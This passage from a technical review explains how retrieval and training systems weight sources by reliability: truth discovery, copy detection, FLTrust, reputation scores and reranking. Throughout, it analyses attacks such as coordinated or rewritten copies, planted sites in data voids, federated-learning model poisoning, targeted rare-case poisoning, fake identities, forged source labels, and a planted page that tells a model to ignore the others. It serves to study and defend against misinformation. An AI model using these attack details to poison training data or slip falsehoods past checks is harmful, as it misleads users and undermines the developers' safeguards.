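where N is the number of sources. The new weights go into the next vote, and this continues until they settle. Excluding "I don't know" means that a small website with few answers loses nothing for what it doesn't cover.

The rescaling reduces the influence of sources that do no better than guessing. If there are N possible answers, a source that guesses at random is right with probability 1/N and gets a weight of zero. A source that does worse gets a negative weight. With nine sources, reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become weights of 7.1 and −0.1. Without rescaling, nine sources with a reliability of 0.1 could together match one with a reliability of 0.9.

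In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Three of the six sources give no answer, two give November 2018, and one gives the correct date, November 2017. The two wrong sources have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights are 0.56 and 0.92, which total 1.48. The correct source has an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so its answer is selected.

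The filter matters because a language model may answer from memory, which gives a bad source credit for what the model already knew. In one test with irrelevant documents, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer 26% of the time, and the filter cut this to 4%. Hwang and colleagues also tested the system with one good source and four bad ones that covered few questions. It answered 49.0% of questions correctly without the filter and 53.7% with it, close to the 54.1% it achieved when given the sources' true reliabilities.

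### How well RA-RAG works

Hwang and colleagues ran their main tests on artificial sources, whose reliability they could set. Each source covered a random 60% of the questions. The hardest version had nine sources, with the good ones right 90% of the time and the bad ones 10%. The system estimated reliability from 200 questions, and its answers were tested on 1,400. The table gives the share of correct answers from Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google.

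| Method | 1 bad source | 4 bad sources | 5 bad sources | 7 bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote with known reliabilities | 74.5% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |
| Simple majority | 74.0% | 63.4% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| Plain RAG | 61.2% | 45.8% | 40.9% | 29.4% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as the vote with known reliabilities. Its advantage over plain RAG comes partly from answering separately for each source, since even the simple majority did much better than plain RAG when one source was bad. The gain from estimating reliability, measured as RA-RAG's lead over the simple majority, grew from zero with one bad source to 23 points with seven. RA-RAG also beat plain RAG and the simple majority in a second set of tests, where reliability varied continuously around an average of 60%.

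RA-RAG can identify two good sources among seven bad ones because the bad sources don't agree with each other. Each bad source picks one of nine false answers at random. On a typical question, the true answer gets about 1.5 votes and the false answers together get about 3.9, but each false answer averages only 0.4. If the seven bad sources had agreed on the same false answer, that answer would have received more than twice as many votes as the true one. The experiment generated every source independently, so it didn't test copying or coordination.

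Asking every source separately takes a lot of computing time, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model processed by 99.1%, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor, but the system needs to do this only occasionally.

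RA-RAG can also estimate reliability well and still give its best source too little weight, because its weights are cruder than Bayes' rule recommends. With nine sources, one that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 7.9, and two that are right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 8.8, so they outvote it. If the sources are independent, Bayes' rule gives each a factor of nA / (1 − A), where A is its accuracy and n is the number of possible false answers. With eight possible false answers, multiplying the two weaker sources' factors gives 144, compared with 792 for the single source.

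Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources, two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news. They took the politicians' claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact and the account's claims from its posts. For each claim, the system retrieved up to 20 Google News results and used voting to estimate whether the claim was true.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share of claims actually true | Verdicts that were correct |
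|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

These estimates are reasonably close, but the politicians' claims were easy to check because there was so much public information about them. If the search returned PolitiFact's own articles, the system may have read some of the answers it was supposed to find. For the politicians, "reliability" is also the share of true claims among those that fact-checkers chose to examine, which may be much lower than the share among everything they said. The account on X was a harder test because few other sources covered its recent posts, and the system judged more of them wrongly.

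The paper also reports a correlation of 0.991 between estimated and actual reliability for the account on X, after varying the mix of true and false posts. But a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates match actual reliability. A system that wrongly rejected 20% of true posts and accepted 20% of false ones would give a source that is right 10% of the time a score of 0.26, and one that is right 90% of the time a score of 0.74. The correlation would be perfect, but the system would overtrust the first source and undertrust the second.

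Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised subjects may have too few sources to compare. They also warn that a reliable source could suddenly publish falsehoods, for instance after someone hacks its account, and the system would keep using the source's old weight until the next update.

### What happens when one source is copied

Suppose two new websites copy all ten of D's answers in the earlier example. On question 1, B and C still give the true answer, but D and its copies give the same false one, which wins by three votes to two. The same happens on questions 2 and 3.

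The method then scores the sources against these accepted answers. D and its copies match all ten and score 1.0. A, B and C match only the seven answers that all the sources agree on, so they score 0.7.

| | A, B and C | D and its copies |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Estimate without the copies | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Estimate with the copies | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the second round, the false answer to question 1 has a weight of 3.0 and the true answer has 1.4, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.5 to 2.1. The accepted answers don't change, so the scores don't either, and the method stops. The rescaling in RA-RAG doesn't help. With six sources, the weights are 5 for D and 3.2 each for A, B and C, which gives the false answer a total of 15 and the true answer 6.4.

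Better reliability estimates wouldn't have prevented this. Even if the method started with the correct scores, the falsehood would outscore the true answer, 2.1 (three times 0.7) to 1.8 (twice 0.9). With ten possible false answers, the more careful Bayesian formula also favors the falsehood, giving D's answer a probability of 61% and the true answer 39%. Both calculations go wrong because they count one opinion three times. If the method could identify the copies and ignore them, the true answer would win, 1.8 to 0.7.

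The example breaks the assumptions that sources make mistakes independently and that the truth has more weighted support than any single falsehood. Truth discovery can tolerate many bad sources if their errors differ, as the test with seven bad sources showed, but here three bad sources that agree are enough to outweigh three good ones. Once the weighted majority is wrong, the method treats the honest sources' correct answers as evidence that those sources are unreliable.

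Copying like this is common on the web. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. Copying can also be deliberate, as in the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites.

### How to detect copying

Two sources that give the same true answer may both simply be right. But there are usually many ways to be wrong, so independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava therefore treat shared false answers as the main evidence of copying. If two sources share k_t true answers and k_f false ones, and disagree on k_d, then

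odds of copying = prior odds × T^k_t × F^k_f × (1 − c)^k_d

where T = (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε) and F = (cn + ε − cε) / ε

Suppose an independent answer has a 20% chance of being false (ε), there are 10 possible false answers (n), a copier copies 80% of its answers (c), and 20% of pairs involve copying. A shared true answer then multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a shared false answer multiplies them by about 40. Each disagreement divides them by 5.

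If the system has accepted the true answers, D and one of its copies share seven true answers and three false ones, which makes the probability of copying over 99.99%. A and B share eight true answers and disagree on two, so the probability that one copied the other is 4%. The method then discounts the copies, counting D's answer as one vote, the first copy as 0.2 and the second as 0.04, for a total of 1.24. The true answer to question 1 has nearly two votes, so it wins.

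But this calculation assumed that the system already had the right answers. If it has accepted D's falsehoods, D and its copy appear to share ten true answers and no false ones, and the probability of copying falls to 61%. The true answer that B and C share on question 1 now looks false, which raises their probability of copying to 59%. After discounting, D's answer still wins by 1.78 votes to 1.53. The method can therefore settle on either the truth or the falsehood, depending on which answers it starts with.

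Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava warn about this problem and look for copying from the first round, before they have accepted any answers. At that stage, they allow for each shared answer to be true or false. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source gets all five right, and two others copy from a third with a few changes. A simple vote gets three employers wrong. Discounting copies corrects two of these errors, and estimating each source's accuracy as well corrects the third. The fully correct source's estimated reliability rises from 0.52 in the first round to 0.97 in the eleventh, while the copied source's ends at 0.40.

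The team also tested the method on real data from 877 online bookstores, which often listed different authors for the same book. The team then compared the results with the author names on the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with the correct authors |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy only | 79% |
| Discounting copies only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with support from similar answers | 89% |
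| TruthFinder | 83% |

Weighting sources by accuracy without accounting for copying helped here, but it did worse than a simple vote in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers. Reweighting therefore doesn't always make copying more harmful, but it can when copying is widespread.

Copy detection also improved the reliability estimates slightly. Among 46 bookstores, the average share of correct listings was 54%. The full method estimated 61%, and the version that ignored copying estimated 62%. TruthFinder, run without its allowance for similar answers, estimated 91%, which was far too high, although it found the correct authors for as many books as a simple vote did.

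Small differences between the methods mean little, because two percentage points are only two books. According to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), public datasets that include every true answer are hard to find. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) examines twelve methods and reports that testing them against only a few known answers biases the comparison.

Being copied often was not a sign of quality either. Ten bookstores each had more than ten likely copiers, and a vote among those ten got only 58% of the books right. This is a reason to be wary of training pipelines that repeat a page more often when it has many duplicates.

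### When machines rewrite the copies

Some tools find copies by looking for shared wording, which a language model can easily change. Copy detection of the kind Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava propose compares answers instead. If a model rewrites D's pages but keeps their claims, D and its copies still share three mistakes. The method can still link them if the system extracts the same answer from each version, as the grouping step in RA-RAG is meant to do.

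The method can also detect copies when the original is missing. In one simulation, the team removed the accurate sources that others had copied from, and the method still found as many true answers as before with at least 50 sources. This suggests the method might also detect websites that take the same errors from one chatbot without copying each other, though the 2009 paper predates such cases.

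A language model can also change the rest of each website, which is a harder problem. An attacker could have it write 20 websites that share one falsehood but otherwise cover different subjects or give different answers. The team's simulations of deliberate falsification show how much this could help the attacker. The team added fake sources to 25 ordinary ones, five of them independent. One fake source produced its own answers, and the others copied some of those and picked the rest at random. All the fake sources gave the same false answer to one target question.

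| Fake original's error rate on other questions | Share copied by the other fakes | Fake sources needed to change one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or 0% | 100% | More than 1,000 |
| 50% | 80% | About 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 |
| 0% | 80% | 4 |

A thousand exact copies failed, but six sources that differed on half their answers succeeded. Four copies also succeeded when their original was right about everything else, because the method came to trust them. Changing many answers is harder for some attackers. The most accurate group needed more than 700 sources to change five answers, while the less accurate group that copied only half its answers needed at most 100 to change 50. The experiment didn't involve language models, but they make this kind of variation much easier to produce.

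Copy detection also needs sources that answer enough of the same questions. Of roughly 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had ten or more books in common. Websites, whose subjects range from medicine to films, will often have less in common than bookstores do. Checking every pair is also a huge task, since the 5.6 million websites that Google scored would make about 16 trillion pairs. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues left copy detection at that scale as an open problem.

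The evidence is weaker still on yes-or-no questions, which have only one false answer. With the same settings as before, a shared falsehood multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 40. Common misconceptions also weaken the evidence, because honest sources can make the same mistake independently. The 2009 paper includes a version that gives less weight to mistakes many sources share, but this could also protect a falsehood that an attacker has spread widely.

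In a data void, the system may find no shared mistakes. If five planted websites are the only ones to mention an invented supplement, the system will accept their claims about it as true. Each pair then appears to share only true answers, which barely raises the estimated probability that one copied the other. If the websites also differ on a few other questions, they will look independent.

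## Checking data providers against trusted data and their own record

Agreement among sources is a poor guide to reliability when many of them copy one another or when few sources cover a subject. Developers can instead compare a provider's data with a *reference set*, a small body of data they know to be good, or count how often the provider's past statements turned out to be true.

### Weighting providers by their distance from a reference set

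*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) proposes a way to train a model on data from many providers of unknown quality. The method gives each provider a weight, because training on everything would let in bad data and training only on the trusted reference set would waste good data.

It begins by measuring how far a provider's data depart from the reference set, a quantity they call the discrepancy:

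dᵢ = the largest value, over all models h, of |error of h on provider i's data − error of h on the reference set|

Here h is any model of the type the developers plan to train. The discrepancy is large if some model does well on one set of data and badly on the other. Suppose the task is to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, and a provider has swapped the two labels. A model that agrees with the labels on 90% of the reference reviews will agree with them on only 10% of the provider's, so the discrepancy is at least 0.8.

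The method then chooses the weights αᵢ, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, to minimise

Σᵢ αᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σᵢ αᵢ² / mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of examples from provider i. The sum on the left is small when most of the weight goes to providers that resemble the reference set. The square root is smallest when each provider's weight is proportional to its number of examples, because a model that relies on few examples is more exposed to chance. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and Konstantinov and Lampert choose it by testing different values on parts of the reference set.

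For example, a small provider has 1,000 examples and a discrepancy of 0.05, and a large one has 10,000 examples and a discrepancy of 0.20. The best weights depend on λ:

| λ | Weight of the small provider | Weight of the large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.7 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | 24% | 76% |
| Very large | 9% | 91% |

When λ is 5, the objective is 0.207 at the best weights, 0.208 if the small provider gets all the weight, and 0.234 if the weights are proportional to each provider's number of examples. At the best weights, each example from the small provider counts about 23 times as much as one from the large provider.

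To test the method, Konstantinov and Lampert divided animal photographs into 60 groups of 500. One group was the reference set and the others represented 59 providers. The team corrupted some of the providers' groups in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images, and trained simple models to answer 85 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal was black. The table shows in how many of the 510 combinations of question and corruption type the method did significantly better than two simpler ones.

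| Corrupted providers | Better than training on all the data | Better than training on the reference set alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 59 | 23% | 99% |
| 30 of 59 | 73% | 95% |
| 50 of 59 | 92% | 87% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 0% |

In the remaining cases the difference was not significant, so the method never did significantly worse than either alternative. It was still useful with 50 corrupted providers, whereas methods that took a median across the providers' separate models failed once more than half were corrupted.

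A provider can get a low weight even if its data are accurate. In another test, the team wanted a model to classify reviews of a book, and offered it reviews of other books and of products such as USB drives. The USB reviews were as honest as the others but less useful for the task. Similarly, an accurate medical database may differ greatly from a reference set of news articles. The weights also depend on the amount of data, so two equally reliable providers can get different weights.

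Every example in these tests had a label to compare, but web text usually has none. To use the method to judge factual accuracy, a language model's developers would need a reference set of claims they had checked. The examples behind Dolma 3's quality filter wouldn't work, because nobody labelled them true or false.

### Scoring contributors by their updates

*Federated learning* trains a shared model on data that stay with their owners, such as phone users or hospitals. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each contributor trains it a little on its own data, and the server combines the resulting changes to the weights, called updates. If the server simply averages the updates, a single malicious contributor can change the model however it likes.

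The server can't compare the data with a reference set because it never receives them. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, compare the updates instead. The server trains the model on a reference set of about 100 examples to obtain its own update, g₀. It then scores contributor i's update, gᵢ, by the cosine of the angle between the two:

trust scoreᵢ = max(0, (gᵢ · g₀) / (|gᵢ| |g₀|))

An update that points away from the server's gets a score of zero. The server rescales all the updates to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores:

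combined update = Σᵢ trust scoreᵢ × (|g₀| / |gᵢ|) gᵢ / Σᵢ trust scoreᵢ

If three contributors have cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, they get two thirds, one third and none of the weight. Multiplying an update by 100 doesn't help an attacker, because the server scales it back down.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one of smartphone sensor readings, with 20% of contributors malicious. Under attacks meant to ruin the model, FLTrust's error rate was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging with no attack. On a dataset of handwritten digits, FLTrust had a 6% error rate under an attack designed specifically against it, while a method that took the median of the updates had a 90% error rate. The contributors were still needed, since a model trained only on the reference set got 21% of digits wrong.

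The reference set has to be representative. When 40% of its examples showed the same digit, instead of the usual 10%, the error rate under attack was still no more than 8%. At 80%, two of the attacks raised it to 86% and 90%. *XFED* (2026) reports the same weakness on a dataset of customer purchases. A good reference set need not be hard to obtain, though. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which applies FLTrust to fine-tuning, points out that a company that has already trained a model on clean data can keep some of that data as a reference set, in this case 1,000 images.

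Later attacks have been more successful. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes an attack that defeated FLTrust and seven other defences by adding one fake contributor for every five genuine ones. The fakes kept pushing the model's weights in the same randomly chosen direction, whereas earlier attacks often changed direction between rounds and partly cancelled themselves out. FLTrust scores each round separately, so pushes that have little effect in one round can build up over many. In one test, the error rate under FLTrust rose from about 3% to 89%.

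The attack needed no information about the genuine contributors or the defence. It also made the model useless, which its owner would soon notice. Someone who wants a model to repeat one falsehood needs it to work normally otherwise.

### What is possible when some providers are dishonest

The 2019 method assumes a fairly weak opponent, who can change the general kind of data a provider supplies but can't choose individual examples. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) studied an opponent who sees all the data and then replaces everything from some of the providers. In their setting, the developers have no reference set.

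They proved that if fewer than half the providers are corrupt, developers can still get as close as they like to the best possible model, given enough data from each provider. When half or more are corrupt, developers may be unable to tell from the data alone which providers to believe. A reference set can identify them, which is how the 2019 method could cope with 50 corrupted providers out of 59.

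The developers must also keep track of which provider supplied each example. If they merge all the data into one dataset and then apply a robust training method, they don't get the same guarantee. Earlier work showed that if an opponent can alter each example with probability α, no method can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α), however much data there is. If α is 10%, that limit is about 11%.

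More data per provider brings the model closer to the best one, but adding providers with only a few examples each may not help. This is a problem for the web, where many sites have few pages on any one subject. Konstantinov and colleagues also assume that all honest providers draw their data from the same distribution, but an encyclopaedia and a forum differ even when both are accurate. The result limits only the average error, so a model can stay within that limit and still be wrong about one subject.

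### Why falsehoods on one topic pass these checks

Suppose a provider supplies 10,000 examples and falsifies the 50 that concern a particular food supplement. This changes any model's average error on the provider's data, and therefore the discrepancy, by at most 0.5 percentage points. An error rate of 20% measured on 100 reference examples has a standard error of 4 points. The change is therefore far too small to notice. A larger reference set would reduce the noise, but it would also have to cover the supplement to show that the provider was wrong about it.

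The cosine in FLTrust has the same weakness. If an attacker takes an honest update and adds a change one tenth as long, at right angles to both that update and the server's, the cosine falls by only 0.5%, for instance from 0.800 to 0.796.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) exploits this weakness by targeting inputs that are natural but unlikely to appear in the training or test data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) includes a rare-case attack in its tests on pictures of fruit. FLTrust reduced the success rate of two other attacks from 88% and 100% under plain averaging to about 11%. The rare-case attack succeeded 38% of the time under FLTrust and 28% under plain averaging, so FLTrust gave no protection against it. The model's accuracy was 49% under this attack and 48% without one. These figures come from a single dataset, but the contrast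 is what we would expect from the calculation.

Ordinary false labels can also be hard to detect from contributors' updates. *FoggyTrust* (2026), which extends FLTrust by scoring contributors in groups of ten, did not improve resistance to swapped labels on two image datasets. Its explanation is that updates from wrongly labelled data are still plausible and consistent with one another.

General tests of the finished model may also miss a narrow falsehood, as they did in the experiments with planted beliefs. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes the same problem with false biomedical facts, though the researchers inserted them by editing 1.1% of the model's weights rather than by poisoning the training data.

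### Keeping a record of past reports

A provider's history can supply evidence that a reference set lacks. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a simple formula for turning a history into a score. They designed it for online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other, but it works equally well for true and false reports. If a source has made r true reports and s false ones, its estimated reliability is

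(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the average estimate that Bayes' rule gives if every reliability from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. A source with no history scores 0.5, and a single true report raises it only to 0.67. A source with seven true reports and one false report scores 0.8.

After 98 true reports, the score is 99/100, or 0.99. If the source then tells ten lies in a row, the score falls only to 99/110, or 0.90. If it then made another false claim, one with a prior probability of 10%, the claim's probability would still rise to 50%. The score would fall to 0.5 only after 98 lies in total.

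The score responds slowly because the formula gives old reports as much weight as new ones. The model behind it assumes that the probability of good behaviour never changes (ElSalamouny, 2009). Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a *forgetting factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies both r and s before each new report. With a factor of 0.9, a report counts as 1 when it arrives, 0.9 after one more report, and about 0.35 after ten more. The total count cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so even a perfect record scores at most 11/12, or 0.92.

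| Forgetting factor and history | Score before the lies | After ten lies | After ten more true reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 998 true reports | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| None, 98 true reports | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.9, long honest record | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.5, long honest record | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Forgetting makes the score fall quickly for the few sources that turn bad, but it also discards evidence about good sources, so the system trusts its best sources too little. A report from a source that is right 99% of the time should raise a claim's probability from 10% to 92%. If forgetting leaves that source's score at 0.92, the report raises the probability only to about 55%.

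Forgetting also lets a source recover easily from lying. With a factor of 0.9, a source that keeps alternating between ten lies and ten true reports would start each run of lies with a score of about 0.70. Slower forgetting makes recovery harder, but it also lets the source tell more lies before its score drops. The best factor depends on how often sources change their behavior, and an attacker who knows the factor can time its own changes to suit it.

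A system can instead penalise bad behaviour more than it rewards good behaviour. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) does this in federated learning, with separate rates for lowering and restoring a contributor's reputation. If one bad report halved a source's score and each good one raised it by 10%, the source would need 73 good reports to recover from ten bad ones. But the score would no longer estimate the probability that the next report is true, so it couldn't be used directly in Bayes' rule. The paper's method also penalises everyone who took part in a bad round, because the server doesn't identify who caused the problem.

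All these scores depend on checking the reports, either by hand or against other sources. If checkers catch only two of the ten lies and leave the rest out of the count, the source with 98 true reports keeps a score of 0.97. Claims about obscure subjects are the hardest to check, so a source can lie about them with the least damage to its record.

### Sources that earn trust in order to abuse it

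A source can also be honest for a while because its owner plans to exploit its reputation later. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious shortly before paying. The sellers' honest sales were a poor guide to what they would do when far more money was at stake.

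No forgetting factor would have protected the buyer, because the formula can lower a source's score only after someone has discovered a lie. An attacker who has just one valuable lie to spread may not need a good score after that.

Weighting the record by what was at stake gives more protection. Jøsang and Ismail suggest that feedback on large transactions could count for more than feedback on small ones. If each of a website's 98 trivial facts counted as a tenth of a report, the site's score would be 0.92 instead of 0.99. Ten lies on important subjects, at full weight, would then lower it to 0.50 instead of 0.90. Like weighting, keeping a separate score for each subject would make a useful reputation harder to build, though a determined attacker could still build one.

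The same problem arises in federated learning, where an attacker may behave well to gain trust and attack later (*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, 2025). To counter this, *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) rates each contributor on its performance, how unusual its updates are and how it has behaved over time, then gradually reduces the influence of suspicious contributors. The paper reports up to 16% more robustness than competing methods in tests with 100 contributors.

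A contributor's history doesn't always expose an attack, however. One of the defences that Xie and colleagues defeated looks for contributors whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. Their fake contributors were deliberately consistent, so it missed them. The team then designed a check for this kind of consistency, and evaded it by randomly changing a small part of the direction of the fake updates each time.

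Tests against fixed patterns of bad behaviour can therefore make a reputation system look safer than it is. Hazard and Singh (2009) found that researchers had no measures for comparing such systems directly, and proposed four based on how a system responds to someone who acts strategically for their own gain.

### New names and false identities

A source can escape a bad record by changing its name. Under the basic beta formula, a new name starts with a score of 0.5, so a source whose score has fallen to 0.37 can raise it by starting again. *Fast, Private, and Protected* gives newcomers the highest possible reputation, so a source would have a reason to change its name after any penalty.

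Starting newcomers lower discourages this but also makes it harder for honest newcomers to earn trust. With the usual formula, a new source needs eight true reports to reach 0.9. If developers use (r + 1)/(r + s + 10), which starts it at 0.1, it needs 80. Someone who buys an expired domain may avoid the wait by taking over its record, unless the developers reset the score when the owner changes.

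Attackers can also run many identities at once. Xie and colleagues note that in federated learning, a single laptop can imitate many phones. FLTrust's rescaling limits the length of each update, but not how many contributors one person can control. On the web, an attacker with 20 sites could earn each one a score of 0.9 by publishing eight accurate reports on it, perhaps the same eight on every site. If a system treated the sites as independent, two of them making the same claim could raise its estimated probability from 10% to 90%.

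False identities can vouch for one another too, as the eBay sellers did. Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to ratings from people with weak reputations and no weight to ratings from people with no history, so an attacker must first build up the false raters' reputations. They also assume that ratings are independent. They don't try to solve the problem of changing identities, and assume that some other system verifies who everyone is. Younesi and colleagues likewise assume that nobody can forge an identity. A website's domain is much weaker evidence of identity, since one person can own many domains and many people can write on one.

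When developers can't verify identities, they can look for contributors who behave too much alike. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* describes an earlier method, FoolsGold, that reduces the influence of contributors whose updates resemble one another. FoolsGold may penalise honest contributors who have similar data, and an attacker can try to evade it by varying the updates.

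## Making answers follow the reliability of their sources

A system can score each source's reliability using agreement among sources, a reference set or a record of past reports. It can then use the scores to choose which pages the model reads, or to change how much each page counts when the model writes the answer. RA-RAG did the second by weighting votes. Other methods use the scores at other points, and even good scores can improve the answer much less than they should.

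### Ranking pages by their source

The simplest method changes the order of the search results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each page's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its type of source:

ranking score = similarity × λ(source type)

They set λ by judgement, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for posts by users, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Multiplying similarity by λ gives 0.40 for a blog with a similarity of 0.80 and 0.54 for a government page with a similarity of 0.60, so the government page moves ahead. The product can only be used to rank pages, because similarity scores aren't probabilities. If similarity were the probability that a page answers the question, and λ the probability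 that its answer is true, the product would be the chance of getting a true answer from that page.

The test used 120 health documents and ten questions. For each question, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept the best five, for a total of 50 places. Relevant documents filled 24 of those places with similarity alone and 36 with the source scores. "Relevant" means on the right topic, so these counts don't measure accuracy.

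Ten of the documents were planted with false or misleading medical claims and labelled as AI-generated or as user posts. Reranking reduced the number of top-five places they took from 16 to 14 out of 50. Results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. One reason may be that reranking can promote only what the search has already found. A planted post with a similarity of 0.80 gets a reranked score of 0.32, which still ranks above a government page with a similarity of 0.35. The larger gain in relevance probably comes from a run without the planted documents, because the top five had an average λ of 0.863, which would be impossible if 28% of them had a λ of 0.40 or less.

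Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also varied the gap between the highest and lowest scores, using four of the questions. Ranking by similarity alone put relevant documents in 10 of 20 places. A gap of 0.25 raised this to 11, and gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 16. They conclude that their choice of scores is robust, but 20 places is a very small sample, and the test changed how far apart the scores were without checking whether each type of source deserved its score.

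The method depends on correct labels. If the blog's owner gets the system to label the blog as a government page, its ranking score rises from 0.40 to 0.72 and it overtakes the real government page. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon report that planted documents with forged labels were harder to suppress. If a government page loses its label through an honest mistake, it becomes "unknown" and its score falls from 0.54 to 0.21.

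An optional step in the same system raises a page's λ according to its three nearest neighbours in the collection, adding 0.10 × similarity × the neighbour's λ for each. An AI-generated page whose neighbours are three peer-reviewed papers, each with a similarity of 0.80, would go from 0.30 to 0.53. This step did no harm on most of the ten questions, but an attacker who knew about it could raise a planted page's λ by writing it to resemble the research it contradicts.

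### Telling the model how far to trust each page

Reranking does not change how the model uses the five pages it receives. Developers can put the score in the model's input, for example by writing "low credibility" in front of a page. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models made little use of such labels until they were trained to.

For the training, the team collected about 15,000 examples with documents marked high, medium or low. GPT-3.5 received the correct answer to each question and wrote an explanation that referred to the labels, and the team fine-tuned smaller models on these explanations. The training labels showed only how well a document matched the question. In the tests, the labels also took account of age and source:

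credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is relevance and S is source reliability, each rated from 1 to 3, and T is the document's age. A highly relevant page that is one threshold old drops from 3 to 2. If its source has the lowest reliability rating, the result is 1, because the formula takes the minimum. An accurate page can therefore be labeled "low" just because it is off topic, so the label isn't an estimate of reliability alone.

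One test had 480 questions about recent news, with three fake articles for every real one. The fake articles always had a low source rating and the real ones a high rating. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

| Model | No labels | Labels, no special training | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
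| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

Adding credibility labels without training lowered the score of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 43.0% to 27.9%. Part of the gain from training was unrelated to credibility. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same kind of questions without labels or explanations, it scored 38.3% on labelled articles, six points below the version trained to use the labels. The gap was larger on questions with outdated documents, where it scored 58.9% and the version trained to use the labels scored 82.6%.

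Even the best model failed on almost four questions in ten, although the ratings always separated the real article from the fakes. These models are old and mostly small, and current ones may well do better with labels. But a better model alone doesn't make labels useful. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes a test of Astute RAG, which sorts retrieved and remembered claims into consistent groups. Keeping each passage's source label raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall.

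Another approach changes the model's internal calculations. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that control how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next step. In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) identify the most influential heads and reduce the attention those heads give to documents with low credibility scores. They report an improvement of more than 20% on questions when some documents contained misinformation, and better results than fine-tuning. The method requires altering the model as it runs, which most users of a commercial chatbot cannot do.

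The share of attention a document receives can differ from the probability that it is right. Suppose an attention head attends equally to two contradictory documents, and a method scales that attention by reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The split becomes 60 to 40, but Bayes' rule gives the better document's answer a probability of 86%. The scaling doesn't ensure that the model gives that answer a probability of 86%, so developers would have to measure the result and adjust the scaling to fit.

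*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each document's reliability by how well it agrees with the others, then passes the scores to the model through either its input or its attention. The method needs no labeled data, but planted pages that agree with each other could earn high scores, as copied websites do in truth discovery.

### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads all its pages together, one page can affect how it treats the rest, for instance by containing a command to ignore them. A system can prevent this by getting an answer from each page separately and then combining the answers by vote, which limits each planted page to one vote. If a planted page displaces an honest one, it can take a vote from the leading answer and give one to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. Two planted pages can therefore erase a lead of at most four votes.

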